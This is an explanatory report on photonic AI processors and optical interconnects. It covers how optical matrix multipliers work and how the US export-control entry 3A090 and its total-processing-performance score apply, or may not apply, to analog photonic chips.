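# Photonic matrix multipliers and optical interconnects under AI chip export rules

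## Two kinds of photonic chip and the rule that scores AI chips

Photonic chips steer light through channels on a piece of silicon or a similar material. AI hardware makers want them for two jobs. A photonic processor uses light to do part of a calculation, usually matrix multiplication. An optical interconnect carries data as light between chips, servers or racks, and does no matrix arithmetic for the user. Both are meant for data centres that train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most powerful data-centre chips to China, and it later extended the requirement to a changing list of other countries.

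Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on a score called total processing performance (TPP). An exporter calculates it from how fast the chip can multiply and add, and the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. The datasheet for a digital electronic chip usually lists both. A photonic processor represents numbers as analog strengths of light, which have no obvious bit length, and an optical interconnect does no multiplication.

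### Why AI chips mostly multiply matrices

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and every number in the new list is a weighted sum of the old ones. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 3 and 5, and two outputs. If the weights for the first output are 2 and 4, that output is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. If the weights for the second are 1 and 6, it is 1 × 3 + 6 × 5 = 33. The weights form a matrix with one row per output, and the layer multiplies that matrix by the list of inputs.

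Hardware computes such sums by repeating one step, D = A × B + C, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. To reach 26, a chip starts with a total of 0, adds 2 × 3 to get 6, then adds 4 × 5. By industry convention, one MAC counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition.

A layer with n inputs and m outputs needs m × n MACs to process a single list, so a layer with 4,096 of each needs about 16.8 million. The other steps in a layer take far less computation. For instance, many networks set negative outputs to zero, which takes one step per output, or 4,096 in this case. Training also consists largely of matrix products, as does attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. Designers who want a faster AI chip therefore start with the MAC, and officials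 did the same when they wanted to measure a chip's performance.

### Computing with light and carrying data with light

In a typical photonic processor, electronics set the strengths of several beams of light to match the inputs. The beams pass through elements that weaken each one according to a weight, and a detector adds up the light that arrives. If the inputs are 3 and 5 and the weights are 2 and 4, the detector's reading, after some rescaling, represents a new number computed from them, 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26.

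An optical interconnect, by contrast, is meant to deliver data unchanged. A transmitter switches light between two or more levels to represent bits, a fibre or an on-chip channel carries the light, and a receiver turns it back into the same bits. If the numbers 3 and 5 go in, 3 and 5 should come out, and any change is an error.

The two kinds of chip differ in whether light does any of the arithmetic. Both use lasers, modulators (devices that vary the light) and detectors, so a parts list is not enough to tell them apart. Packaging is not enough either. In co-packaged optics, a manufacturer puts optical transmitters and receivers in the same package as a switch or processor chip, so an ordinary electronic processor may come with optical links.

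Interconnects still affect how much arithmetic gets done. A large model is spread over many chips that exchange intermediate results, and a chip does no useful multiplication while it waits for data. Faster links shorten the wait but do not raise a chip's theoretical peak performance, which is used to calculate TPP.

### How a US export control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Part 774 of those regulations contains the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry for advanced computing chips is 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components, as opposed to software (D) or technology (E). A parallel entry, 4A090, covers computers and assemblies that contain such chips.

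An exporter first classifies the product by comparing it with the technical descriptions on the list. The matching entry gives one or more reasons for control, and each reason determines which destinations require a licence. For 3A090 the important reason is "regional stability". If the destination requires a licence, the exporter must apply to BIS for one unless a licence exception covers the export. The policy for reviewing applications can make a licence requirement close to a ban. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created 3A090, it required a licence for China and announced that it would review most applications under a presumption of denial.

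The same rule created a lower tier, 3A991.p, for less capable chips. BIS controls that tier only for anti-terrorism reasons, which in 2022 meant a licence requirement for Iran, Syria and North Korea. Unless another rule applied, a Chinese customer could buy a 3A991.p chip without a licence, while a 3A090 chip required one. Other rules often do apply, because BIS also restricts sales to companies on its Entity List and sales for certain uses, such as supercomputers in China. Those restrictions can cover products with a less strict classification.

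US rules also cover some chips that never pass through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, a chip made abroad can fall under US jurisdiction if its maker relied on specified US technology or software, or on a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. Much of the world's chip industry uses American design software and manufacturing tools, so the rule can cover many foreign-made chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that BIS kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide destination scope in November 2026.

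Being made in Taiwan or Europe therefore does not exempt a photonic processor from US control. But this particular rule covers only foreign-made chips that meet the parameters for advanced computing items. If a photonic processor does not meet them, being made with American tools does not bring it under US control by this rule, and the question is again how the processor is classified.

### Calculating total processing performance

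The definition of TPP sits in the technical notes to 3A090. The February 2025 correction to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the entry with its notes, and the formula there is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of MACs per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because a MAC is conventionally counted as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS can match the TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or teraFLOPS figure on a datasheet.

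In BIS's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion integer operations a second on 8-bit numbers performs 300 trillion MACs, so its score is 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion floating-point operations a second on 16-bit numbers performs 150 trillion MACs and gets the same score, 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. Halving the length of the numbers and doubling the rate leaves the score unchanged. It is easy to enter the datasheet's 600 as MacTOPS by mistake, which counts the factor of 2 twice and gives 9,600.

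The notes settle several other points that come up with real chips:

- The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Multiplying an 8-bit number by a 4-bit number counts as 8 bits. The running total may well be 32 bits long, but the total is not an input to the multiplication and does not count.
- If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP.
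- Some chips skip the zeros in matrices that contain many of them, and their makers advertise a higher speed for it. BIS uses the speed for dense matrices, without the skipping.
- The rate is the theoretical maximum, and BIS assumes it to be the highest value the manufacturer claims for the chip. A chip that spends half its time waiting for data gets no discount.

A second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the processing). Only dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional kind used in modern manufacturing processes, count towards the area. The rule uses density to cover small but efficient chips, which a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers to replace a big one.

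The two main paragraphs of 3A090 combine the numbers as follows.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

An imaginary data-centre chip has two processing units, one performing 100 trillion MACs a second at 16 bits and the other 50 trillion at 8 bits. The first contributes 3,200 and the second 800, for a TPP of 4,000. That is below the 4,800 threshold, so the chip's classification depends on its performance density. With 600 square millimetres of qualifying silicon, the density is 6.67 and the chip falls under 3A090.a. With the same processing units and 800 square millimetres, the density is 5.0 and the chip falls under 3A090.b.

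A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is outside both paragraphs if its TPP is below 4,800. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside AI processors. BIS measures this memory by its data rate per square millimetre of package instead of by TPP.

All of these calculations assume that the chip qualifies for scoring. Paragraphs .a and .b both begin with integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units", and "digital" does not clearly fit a processor that multiplies in analog form.

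### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first version of 3A090, which BIS released on 7 October 2022, expressly included computing units that use photonics. It applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips above a minimum rate.

A year later BIS rewrote entry 3A090, partly "to simplify the calculations required" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Commenters had complained that the 2022 rule was complex, and one said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, a description the agency rejected. BIS replaced the old paragraph .a and its four subparagraphs with the present .a and .b, and removed the mention of photonics and the minimum data rate from the main control. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to many other countries in its Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover destinations that raise security, missile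 or arms-embargo concerns. These changes took effect on 17 November 2023, and in April 2024 the agency issued corrections and clarifications in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

Four more changes followed between December 2024 and February 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened the controls' reach over foreign-made goods and added the control on high-bandwidth memory. In mid-January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips. A day later, BIS published the due-diligence rule for chip factories and packaging companies, which must now presume that an advanced logic chip they want to export is a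 3A090.a data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, for example with an attestation from an approved designer. The February 2025 correction fixed the licence table in 3A090.

The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. The 2026 rule restores the earlier licence requirements for the D-group countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting conditions.

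Its main new provision concerns data centres. Since 2009, BIS had held that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That equals 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800 each. The control covers items classified under 3A090 (except memory), 4A090 and related entries, so a chip's classification now helps determine whether an exporter needs a licence to supply it to such a data centre.

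### The text of 3A090 in December 2026

The words "digital processing units" and the TPP notes are very probably still in force. Both were in the entry when BIS reprinted it in February 2025, and the later changes that bear on 3A090 concern other things. In April 2026, BIS gave chip designers until 31 December to apply for approved status, which matters for the due-diligence presumption (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The agency's summary of the November 2026 rule describes new licence requirements, fewer ways to overcome that presumption and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster list the same changes. Neither account includes a new formula or new thresholds, and the 12,000,000 limit would make little sense if BIS had stopped using TPP.

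This is an inference, however. The November rule amends part 774, which contains 3A090 and its notes, and a summary can leave out a small wording change that would matter a great deal to a maker of analog chips, so an exporter with a photonic product should check the amended entry itself.

The February 2025 wording of the rule raises a different question for each kind of photonic chip. For a photonic processor, the question is whether the score can be calculated at all, since the calculation requires a digital processing unit, a count of MACs and a bit length. For an optical interconnect, which has no MACs to count, the question is whether any part of the rule applies.

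## How an optical matrix multiplier works

A photonic processor takes in and returns digital numbers, using light only for the arithmetic in between. The small layer from the previous section can serve as an example. Its inputs are 3 and 5, its weights are 2 and 4 for one output and 1 and 6 for the other, and the correct results are 26 and 33.

### From digital numbers to light and back

Lightelligence's product page, *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine*, lists the steps in order for PACE, its 64 × 64 optical multiplier. For the small layer, the steps would be as follows.

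| Step | What happens | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory | Supplies the inputs as bits, 0011 and 0101 | Digital |
| Digital-to-analog converter (DAC) | Turns each number into a proportional voltage | Digital in, analog out |
| Modulators | Set one beam to 3 units of light and another to 5 | Analog |
| Optical network | Applies the weights to the beams | Analog |
| Photodetectors | Turn the light into currents proportional to 26 and 33 | Analog |
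| Amplifier | Turns each weak current into a measurable voltage | Analog |
| Analog-to-digital converter (ADC) | Rounds each voltage to the nearest number it can represent | Analog in, digital out |
| Logic and memory | Process and store the results, ready for the next layer | Digital |

The signal is analog between the digital-to-analog converter and the analog-to-digital converter (ADC), so small errors carry through the calculation. In a digital circuit, a voltage slightly below its target still counts as a 1, which removes small errors at every step. But if an optical modulator lets through 3.1 units of light instead of 3, the extra 0.1 goes through the weights and into the sum, and the ADC rounds a total that includes the error.

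The weights also start out as digital numbers, and another set of DACs loads them into the optical network. Loading them can be far slower than the other steps. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) report building a machine with nine inputs and three outputs. Its input DACs produce 4 billion samples a second, but reloading its 27 weights takes 62 milliseconds, mostly because of the control electronics. The machine therefore keeps its weights fixed while a long series of inputs passes through.

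Designers want large arrays because they perform more MACs per conversion. An array with n inputs and n outputs performs n² MACs for each list of inputs, with n conversions on the way in and n on the way out. That makes 4 MACs per conversion at 8 × 8 and 64 at 128 × 128. Higher precision, however, increases the power each converter needs. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) models a converter's power as proportional to its sampling rate and doubling with each extra bit, so an 8-bit converter needs 16 times the power of a 4-bit one at the same speed.

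### Meshes of Mach-Zehnder interferometers

A Mach-Zehnder interferometer has two inputs and two outputs. A coupler splits the incoming light between two arms, a phase shifter delays the light in one arm by a fraction of a wavelength, and a second coupler recombines the arms. The delay decides how much of the light leaves by each output, because the waves reinforce each other at one and cancel at the other. A second phase shifter sits on one of the inputs. Clements, Humphreys and colleagues (2016), in *An Optimal Design for Universal Multiport Interferometers*, describe the whole device by two settings, θ for the split and φ for the phase at the input. Its 2 × 2 transfer matrix, with a semicolon between the rows, is

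T(θ, φ) = [ eⁱᵠ cos θ, −sin θ ; eⁱᵠ sin θ, cos θ ]

If the waves coming in have amplitudes a and b, the waves going out have amplitudes

output 1 = eⁱᵠ cos θ × a − sin θ × b

output 2 = eⁱᵠ sin θ × a + cos θ × b

When φ is zero, this rotates the pair (a, b) by the angle θ. If the amplitude is 1 at the first input and 0 at the second, and θ is 30°, the output amplitudes are 0.87 and 0.5. Power is the square of amplitude, so 75% of the light leaves by one output and 25% by the other, and none is lost. A matrix that preserves total power in this way is called unitary.

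A mesh of N(N − 1)/2 interferometers can apply any unitary matrix to N beams. Clements and colleagues prove this with a procedure that also programs the mesh. It multiplies the target matrix by a series of T matrices, choosing θ and φ each time to make one more element zero. When only the diagonal is left, reversing the steps gives the target as a product of T matrices, each of which gives the settings of one interferometer. Their design loses less light than an older triangular one with the same number of interferometers, because its longest path crosses N of them instead of 2N − 3. For 64 beams, that is 64 instead of 125.

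Neural-network weights almost never form a unitary matrix. *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits* (Shen, Harris and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix M into UΣV*. U and V* are unitary, so a mesh can implement each, and Σ is diagonal, so a row of attenuators can implement it.

For the small layer, the V* mesh rotates the inputs (3, 5) to (5.62, −1.57). Σ should then multiply these two values by 7.47 and 1.07. Attenuators can only weaken light, so the chip divides both factors by 7.47. The first beam then passes unchanged and the second drops to 14% of its amplitude, which gives (5.62, −0.22). The U mesh rotates this pair to (3.48, 4.42). Multiplying by 7.47 after the readout gives 26 and 33.

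In such a chip, the weight 4 comes from the combined effect of all the settings, and no single component holds it. Changing the weight can mean changing every setting, which makes it awkward to count operations component by component. The design is also awkward for some AI models. Zhu and colleagues note that mesh designs usually rely on slow phase shifters, which suit weights that rarely change. In attention, both matrices are computed from the text the model is reading, so both change with the text.

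A mesh represents a minus sign by shifting the wave half a wavelength. An ordinary photodetector measures only power, which is the same for −1.57 as for 1.57, so a design that needs signed outputs has to compare the light with a reference beam.

### One wavelength for each input

The second approach gives each input its own colour of light. All the colours travel down one waveguide, and a row of weights, one per colour, dims each by a different amount. The row ends at a photodetector, whose current depends on the total power that reaches it. Waves of sufficiently different colours do not interfere there, as *A silicon photonic modulator neuron* (2018) explains, so their powers add.

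Suppose the 3 travels on one colour and the 5 on another. A weight can let through at most all of the light, so the chip divides every weight by the largest, which is 6. The row for the first output lets through 2/6 of the first colour and 4/6 of the second, so its detector receives 1 + 3.33 = 4.33 units. The row for the second output lets through 1/6 and 6/6, so its detector receives 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 units. Multiplying these readings by 6 gives 26 and 33.

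Each weight is set by a physical component, often a microring resonator. This is a tiny loop of waveguide that draws light of one colour out of the main channel, and tuning the loop changes how much light it draws. An early chip, described in *Neuromorphic Silicon Photonic Networks* (2016), linked four nodes through 16 ring weights. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) notes that rings are compact but sensitive to small changes in temperature. Other designs use phase-change materials, which keep their setting without power. According to *SKYLIGHT* (2026), early versions wore out quickly, stored few bits and absorbed too much light.

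Optical power cannot be negative, so these arrays need another way to represent negative weights. The Meyer machine, which uses small absorbing modulators instead of rings, sends light through a main row and a reference row and subtracts the reference reading from the main one. It represents a weight of −0.3 by letting less light through the main row than through the reference row.

### Multiplying two beams at the detector

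Meshes and ring arrays both hold the weights in hardware. In *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018), Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues proposed sending the weights as light too. The inputs arrive one after another as pulses in one beam, and the weights for a given output arrive in step with them in a second beam. The two beams meet at a beam splitter with a photodetector behind each exit, and the circuit subtracts one detector's current from the other's.

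Subtracting one detector's reading from the other's gives twice the product of the input and the weight. One exit carries the sum of the two waves and the other carries their difference, each with half the power. When the input is 3 and the weight is 2, the detectors register (3 + 2)²/2 = 12.5 and (3 − 2)²/2 = 0.5. The difference is 12, which is twice 3 × 2. The next pair, 5 and 4, gives 40.5 − 0.5 = 40, or twice 5 × 4. A capacitor collects the charge from both pulses, 52 in total, and half of that is 26, the sum of the two products. In general, the charge for output i is proportional to the sum over j of Aᵢⱼxⱼ, where A holds the weights and x the inputs. This also works for negative values, because a negative wave swaps the roles of the two exits and so reverses the sign of the difference.

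Each output needs only one detector pair, however long the list of inputs, and the pair's ADC reads out once per list instead of once per pulse. The weights can change with every pulse, but they must be generated as fast as the inputs, which Hamerly and colleagues call the main caveat of their design. They propose splitting each weight beam over many detectors and processing a large batch of inputs at once, so that each conversion of a weight serves the whole batch. The input and weight beams must also come from the same laser and travel paths of nearly equal length.

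A simpler variant puts two modulators in a row. The first sets the brightness of the light according to the input, the second dims it according to the weight, and a receiver adds up the charge over time. The chip in *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* runs an entire layer with two modulators, at 60 billion weights a second. Each multiply-accumulate (MAC) counts as two operations, which gives the 120 billion operations per second in the title.

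### Free-space and diffractive optics

A free-space multiplier sends light through open space instead of a chip's waveguides. An array of light spots passes through an array of weights, and lenses focus all the products for one output onto one detector. If the list of inputs is long enough, the detector receives plenty of light even when each product contributes less than one photon on average. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) is named for this effect.

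Diffractive systems fix the weights in the shape of a surface that scatters the light. ACCEL, the chip described in *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks*, performs 4,600 trillion operations a second, more than 99% of them in the optics, and passes the detector currents to an analog electronic circuit without an ADC in between. It classified images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with 85.5% accuracy. But a fixed surface always applies the same matrix, so unlike a GPU, it cannot load another model's weights.

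### Lightmatter, PACE and their ancestor

*Nature Photonics* published the Shen and Harris experiment in 2017, and most later papers in the field cite it. The chip had 56 interferometers, and the team used enough of them to form a 4 × 4 matrix. The network had to identify which of four vowels a person had spoken, using four numbers per recording. The team had 360 samples from 90 speakers and trained the network on half of them with a conventional computer. On the other half, the optical network got 138 of 180 right (76.7%), while a simulation of the same network got 165 (91.7%). Shen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to imprecise phase settings and detector noise. They still expected the design to become at least 100 times faster and 1,000 times more energy-efficient than the electronics of the time.

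The paper's first two authors went on to Lightelligence and Lightmatter, and in April 2025 each company described a much larger machine in *Nature*. Lightmatter's has six chips in one package, including four 128 × 128 photonic cores. According to *A New Kind of Computer*, an article by Lightmatter founder Nick Harris, the package contains about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. It performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. If every core uses its full array, each processes about 500 million input lists a second, which is slow for optics.

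Two techniques let the optical multiplier run ordinary AI models. The first is a number format in which a block of numbers shares one scale factor. For example, a block containing 0.3, −5 and 12 becomes 0.025, −0.42 and 1 before it enters the optics, and digital logic multiplies the result by 12 afterwards. The second is an amplifier in front of the analog-to-digital converter (ADC), which magnifies the summed signal so that small differences are not lost in rounding. Digital logic then divides the gain back out. The gain has to be a compromise because the largest sums may exceed the ADC's range once amplified.

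With these measures, the processor ran the image model ResNet, the language model BERT and a system that plays Atari games. Liu and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, a test with small photographs in ten categories, ResNet-18 reached 97.8% of its accuracy with 32-bit digital arithmetic, without retraining. They work for Lightelligence, a competitor of the processor's maker, so they are less likely to be biased in the processor's favor.

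PACE has a 64 × 64 array and a 1 GHz clock, and completes a multiplication in about 3 nanoseconds with an average accuracy of 7.61 bits. That figure describes the size of the errors, not the length of the inputs. In the published experiment, each input was a single bit, light or dark (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). The chip was solving Ising problems, in which each of 64 variables is either up or down and the goal is to find the combination with the lowest energy. It starts from a random combination, multiplies it by the matrix of interactions, compares each result with a threshold to get a new combination, and repeats this thousands of times. A little noise is useful because it can move the search away from a bad solution. Dumé reports a speed advantage of 500 times over the best GPU systems, but this is for one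 kind of optimization problem and is little guide to how PACE would perform on a language model.

Accounts differ on how much of the computation in these two machines is optical. Lightelligence describes the light as passing through the whole matrix before it reaches the detectors. Meyer and colleagues class both machines as hybrids that modulate the inputs optically but accumulate electronically, so the circuit adds currents rather than light. In either case, the addition is analog and happens before the ADC.

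Lightelligence has since moved closer to AI work. Its product page *PACE® 2* lists a 128 × 128 optical matrix running at 1 GHz with 4-bit inputs, on a plug-in card released in 2025. The optical part and an electronic matrix unit on the same card each peak at 32 trillion operations a second. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, September 2025) describes a Microsoft machine meant for both tasks.

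### The results of 2026

Meyer and colleagues described their processor in April 2026. It is tiny, but it is a complete system in a standard rack, and they report its errors in unusual detail. A single pass through the optics gives results that are off by 19.4% on average. Repeating each product four times and averaging the results reduces the error to 10.9%. More repetition reduces it further until it levels off near 3%, mostly because the weights themselves are slightly wrong. In the averaging mode, the machine recognised 98.1% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test. It correctly classified 72.0% of a sample of 400 CIFAR-10 photographs, where larger matrices gave systematic errors more chance to build up.

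Other groups aimed for speed. *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup that multiplied beams at a detector at 128 billion samples a second with about 6 bits of accuracy. At such speeds the electronics and modulators distort the signal, so the team measured the distortion in advance and altered the inputs to cancel it. At 40 billion samples a second, this cut the error from 6.0% to 1.6%. The setup classified 94 of 102 MNIST digits correctly, against 97 for a digital computer. It had only one multiplier, though, so it had to compute the ten weighted sums of 784 pixels for each digit one after another.

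Several of the same researchers are behind Opticore, a start-up in Berkeley. *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* (Hamerly, 2026), presented at a conference in July 2026, describes the company's 256 × 256 version, which computes with up to 7 bits at 20 billion samples a second. Hamerly puts the "total potential throughput" at 1,000 trillion operations a second. The 256 × 100 detectors for which the company demonstrated a perfect yield would reach that figure if they all worked at once. The modulator array has 64 channels, too few to supply separate data to every row and column, so the processor has probably not reached this throughput.

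| Machine | Array | Samples per second, per channel | Precision | Neural-network test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | Four of 128 × 128 | About 0.5 billion (inferred) | 16-bit block format | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 97.8% of 32-bit accuracy |
| PACE | 64 × 64 | 1 billion | 7.61 bits | None (Ising problems) |
| Meyer and colleagues | 9 × 3 | 1 billion | 10.9% error with averaging | MNIST 98.1%, CIFAR-10 72.0% |
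| Zhou and colleagues | One multiplier | 128 billion | 6 bits | MNIST 92.2% |
| Hamerly | 256 × 256 | 20 billion | Up to 7 bits | Qwen2.5-0.5, a small language model |

The precision column mixes a number format with measured errors, so its entries do not compare directly.

Headline speeds in this field generally deserve suspicion. *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of designs that combine many colours, many paths and fast modulators. One design has a projected speed of 262 trillion operations a second, from 16 × 16 × 16 parallel products at 32 billion symbols a second. In the experiment, the researchers drove one input modulator and one weight modulator and switched them from path to path. A single path at that rate performs 64 billion operations a second, 1/4,096 of the projection.

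Morison and colleagues also modelled such a machine running all its paths together. Faster signals occupy a wider band of colours, so neighbouring channels begin to overlap. For 4-bit results, the number of colours times the symbol rate cannot exceed about 1.1 trillion a second in the usual telecom band. In practice, the optical amplifiers reach their limits before that point. The best 4-bit design in the model reaches 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt.

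Higher speed also reduces accuracy in small experiments. The eight-weight chip in *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026) classified iris flowers by species with 93.3% accuracy at up to 30 billion symbols a second per channel. Accuracy fell to 83.3% at 60 billion, the rate at which the chip reaches its top speed of 0.96 trillion operations a second.

The 2017 predictions about energy efficiency have not come true so far. Lightmatter's figures work out to about 0.82 trillion operations per second per watt. Meyer and colleagues give 0.022 for their own prototype, based on a projected power draw of 2.5 watts, and 5.65 for Nvidia's H200 GPU. Without the speed-up from skipping zeros, the Nvidia figure would be about half as large, which is still more than three times Lightmatter's. Zhou and colleagues estimate 3 for their multiplier, but they assume it does complex-number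 calculations at 128 billion samples per second, and they ran those calculations at only 100 million.

### Why the rest stays electronic

Between two matrix products, a neural network applies a nonlinear function, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Without this step, a deep network would be no more capable than one layer, because two matrix products in a row are equivalent to a single product with a different matrix. Light is poorly suited to this step because beams mostly pass through each other without effect, although the same property helps one waveguide carry many signals. Materials that respond nonlinearly tend to need intense light. Shen and colleagues wanted to use such a material eventually, but in their experiment they measured the light after each layer, applied the function electronically and sent in new light.

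Doing the nonlinear steps optically would also gain little, because they are few compared with the MACs. In the Meyer machine, digital electronics handled all the nonlinear steps, and the optics still did 97.5% of the computation on MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. A 128 × 128 array holds 16,384 weights, and a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has 1,024 times as many. The processor has to cut the layer into blocks, load each in turn, and store the partial results until it can add them up. The 16 × 16 chip in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) processes large matrices this way. The chip cannot hold light in place until the next block is loaded, and optical components are orders of magnitude larger than transistors, so the weights and partial sums are kept in ordinary digital memory. Phase-change cells can hold weights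 in the optics, but Liu and colleagues list slow switching and limited endurance among their drawbacks, and both are problems for a chip that constantly reloads its weights.

Electronics control the optics, which need constant adjustment. A small change in temperature alters the light's path enough to spoil a calculation. Lightmatter stabilises each of its roughly one million photonic elements with dedicated circuits. PACE uses a temperature regulator and stored tables that translate each number into the right setting for its DACs.

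A few groups are trying to do more of the network's computation optically. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes a chip that performs the nonlinear steps as well as the matrix products. In *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence*, Zhou and Dong (2026) say the field faces a strategic choice between fully optical networks and larger engines for the matrix products alone. Lightmatter and Lightelligence have chosen the engines for matrix products. Their processors, described in the *Nature* papers, therefore contain a good deal of conventional silicon, made in a 12-nanometre process for Lightmatter's chip and a 28-nanometre process for Lightelligence's PACE.

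## Whether a photonic processor counts as a digital processing unit

An optical multiplier is analog, but the main paragraphs of 3A090 apply to integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units". When BIS removed the 2022 language on analog hardware, it kept the word "digital" without defining it. The resulting text has at least three possible readings, which give different answers for the same chip.

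### The 2022 and 2023 texts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule sorted the arithmetic hardware on a chip into three kinds. Paragraph a.1 covered digital processors that execute machine instructions, such as CPU cores. Paragraph a.2 covered other digital arithmetic units. Paragraph a.3 covered "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" units, where the last two terms refer to signals with more than two levels. For a chip that combined several kinds, paragraph a.4 added their scores. The threshold was 4,800 in all four paragraphs, and a chip was controlled only if it also met the minimum data rate.

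BIS called the hardware in a.2 and a.3 a 'primitive computational unit'. Such a unit takes one or more inputs, may hold adjustable weights and produces one or more outputs. The inputs, weights and outputs can all be analog signal levels. BIS gave ten examples, including multiply-accumulate units, floating-point units, analog multipliers and "processing units using photonics or non-linear optics". A mesh of interferometers with detectors at its outputs easily fits this description. Under the rule, an exporter could score such a mesh by counting 2N − 1 operations for each output computed from N inputs and using a fixed factor of 8 in place of a bit length.

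| Subject | 2022 entry | 2023 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Digital processors that run instructions | a.1 | "Digital processing units" |
| Other digital arithmetic units | a.2 | Probably also "digital processing units" |
| Analog, multi-value and multi-level units | a.3 | No paragraph |
| Chips that combine several kinds | a.4 adds the scores | One score "aggregated over all processing units" |
| Photonics among the examples | Yes | No |
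| Note listing neural and in-memory processors | Yes | Yes |

The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the 2023 wording in its February 2025 reprint of the entry, although the note on neural and in-memory processors had moved from Note 1 to Note 3.

### The reasons BIS gave

In the preamble to the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not explain why it dropped the analog paragraph. It responds to six topics that commenters raised about 3A090. One commenter complained that the 2022 entry did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. Another asked for a formula. A third pointed out that a programmable chip has no inherent calculating capability to measure. BIS considered a practical guide to the calculation but, after consulting a technical advisory committee, decided to simplify the text instead.

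All of this concerns how to calculate a score. Neither the six responses nor the explanation of the new paragraphs mentions analog or photonic hardware. A reason could appear in the comment letters, which BIS only summarises in the preamble, or in its published questions and answers.

BIS most likely left out the analog paragraph to simplify the rule, since that paragraph needed its own counting rule and scoring factor. BIS may have decided that analog chips were not worth the extra text, or it may have assumed that the shorter text still covered them.

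### Whether a photonic chip is an integrated circuit

A product that is not an integrated circuit is outside 3A090, however "digital" is defined. Most photonic processors are easy to classify as integrated circuits, because the entry refers to the Note to 3A001.a for examples, and optical integrated circuits are one of the seven types listed there.

As of August 2026, part 772 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, defines an optical integrated circuit as a monolithic or hybrid integrated circuit with at least one part that senses light, emits light or performs an optical or electro-optical function. "Monolithic" means that the circuit elements are formed in or on a single piece of semiconducting material and are inseparable. "Hybrid" means that several circuits or components are joined by normal chip-making methods into a unit that is replaced as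 a whole and not normally taken apart. At least one device in a hybrid circuit must be unencapsulated, with no package of its own.

A silicon chip with modulators, an interferometer mesh and photodetectors meets the monolithic definition. Some other designs are less clear:

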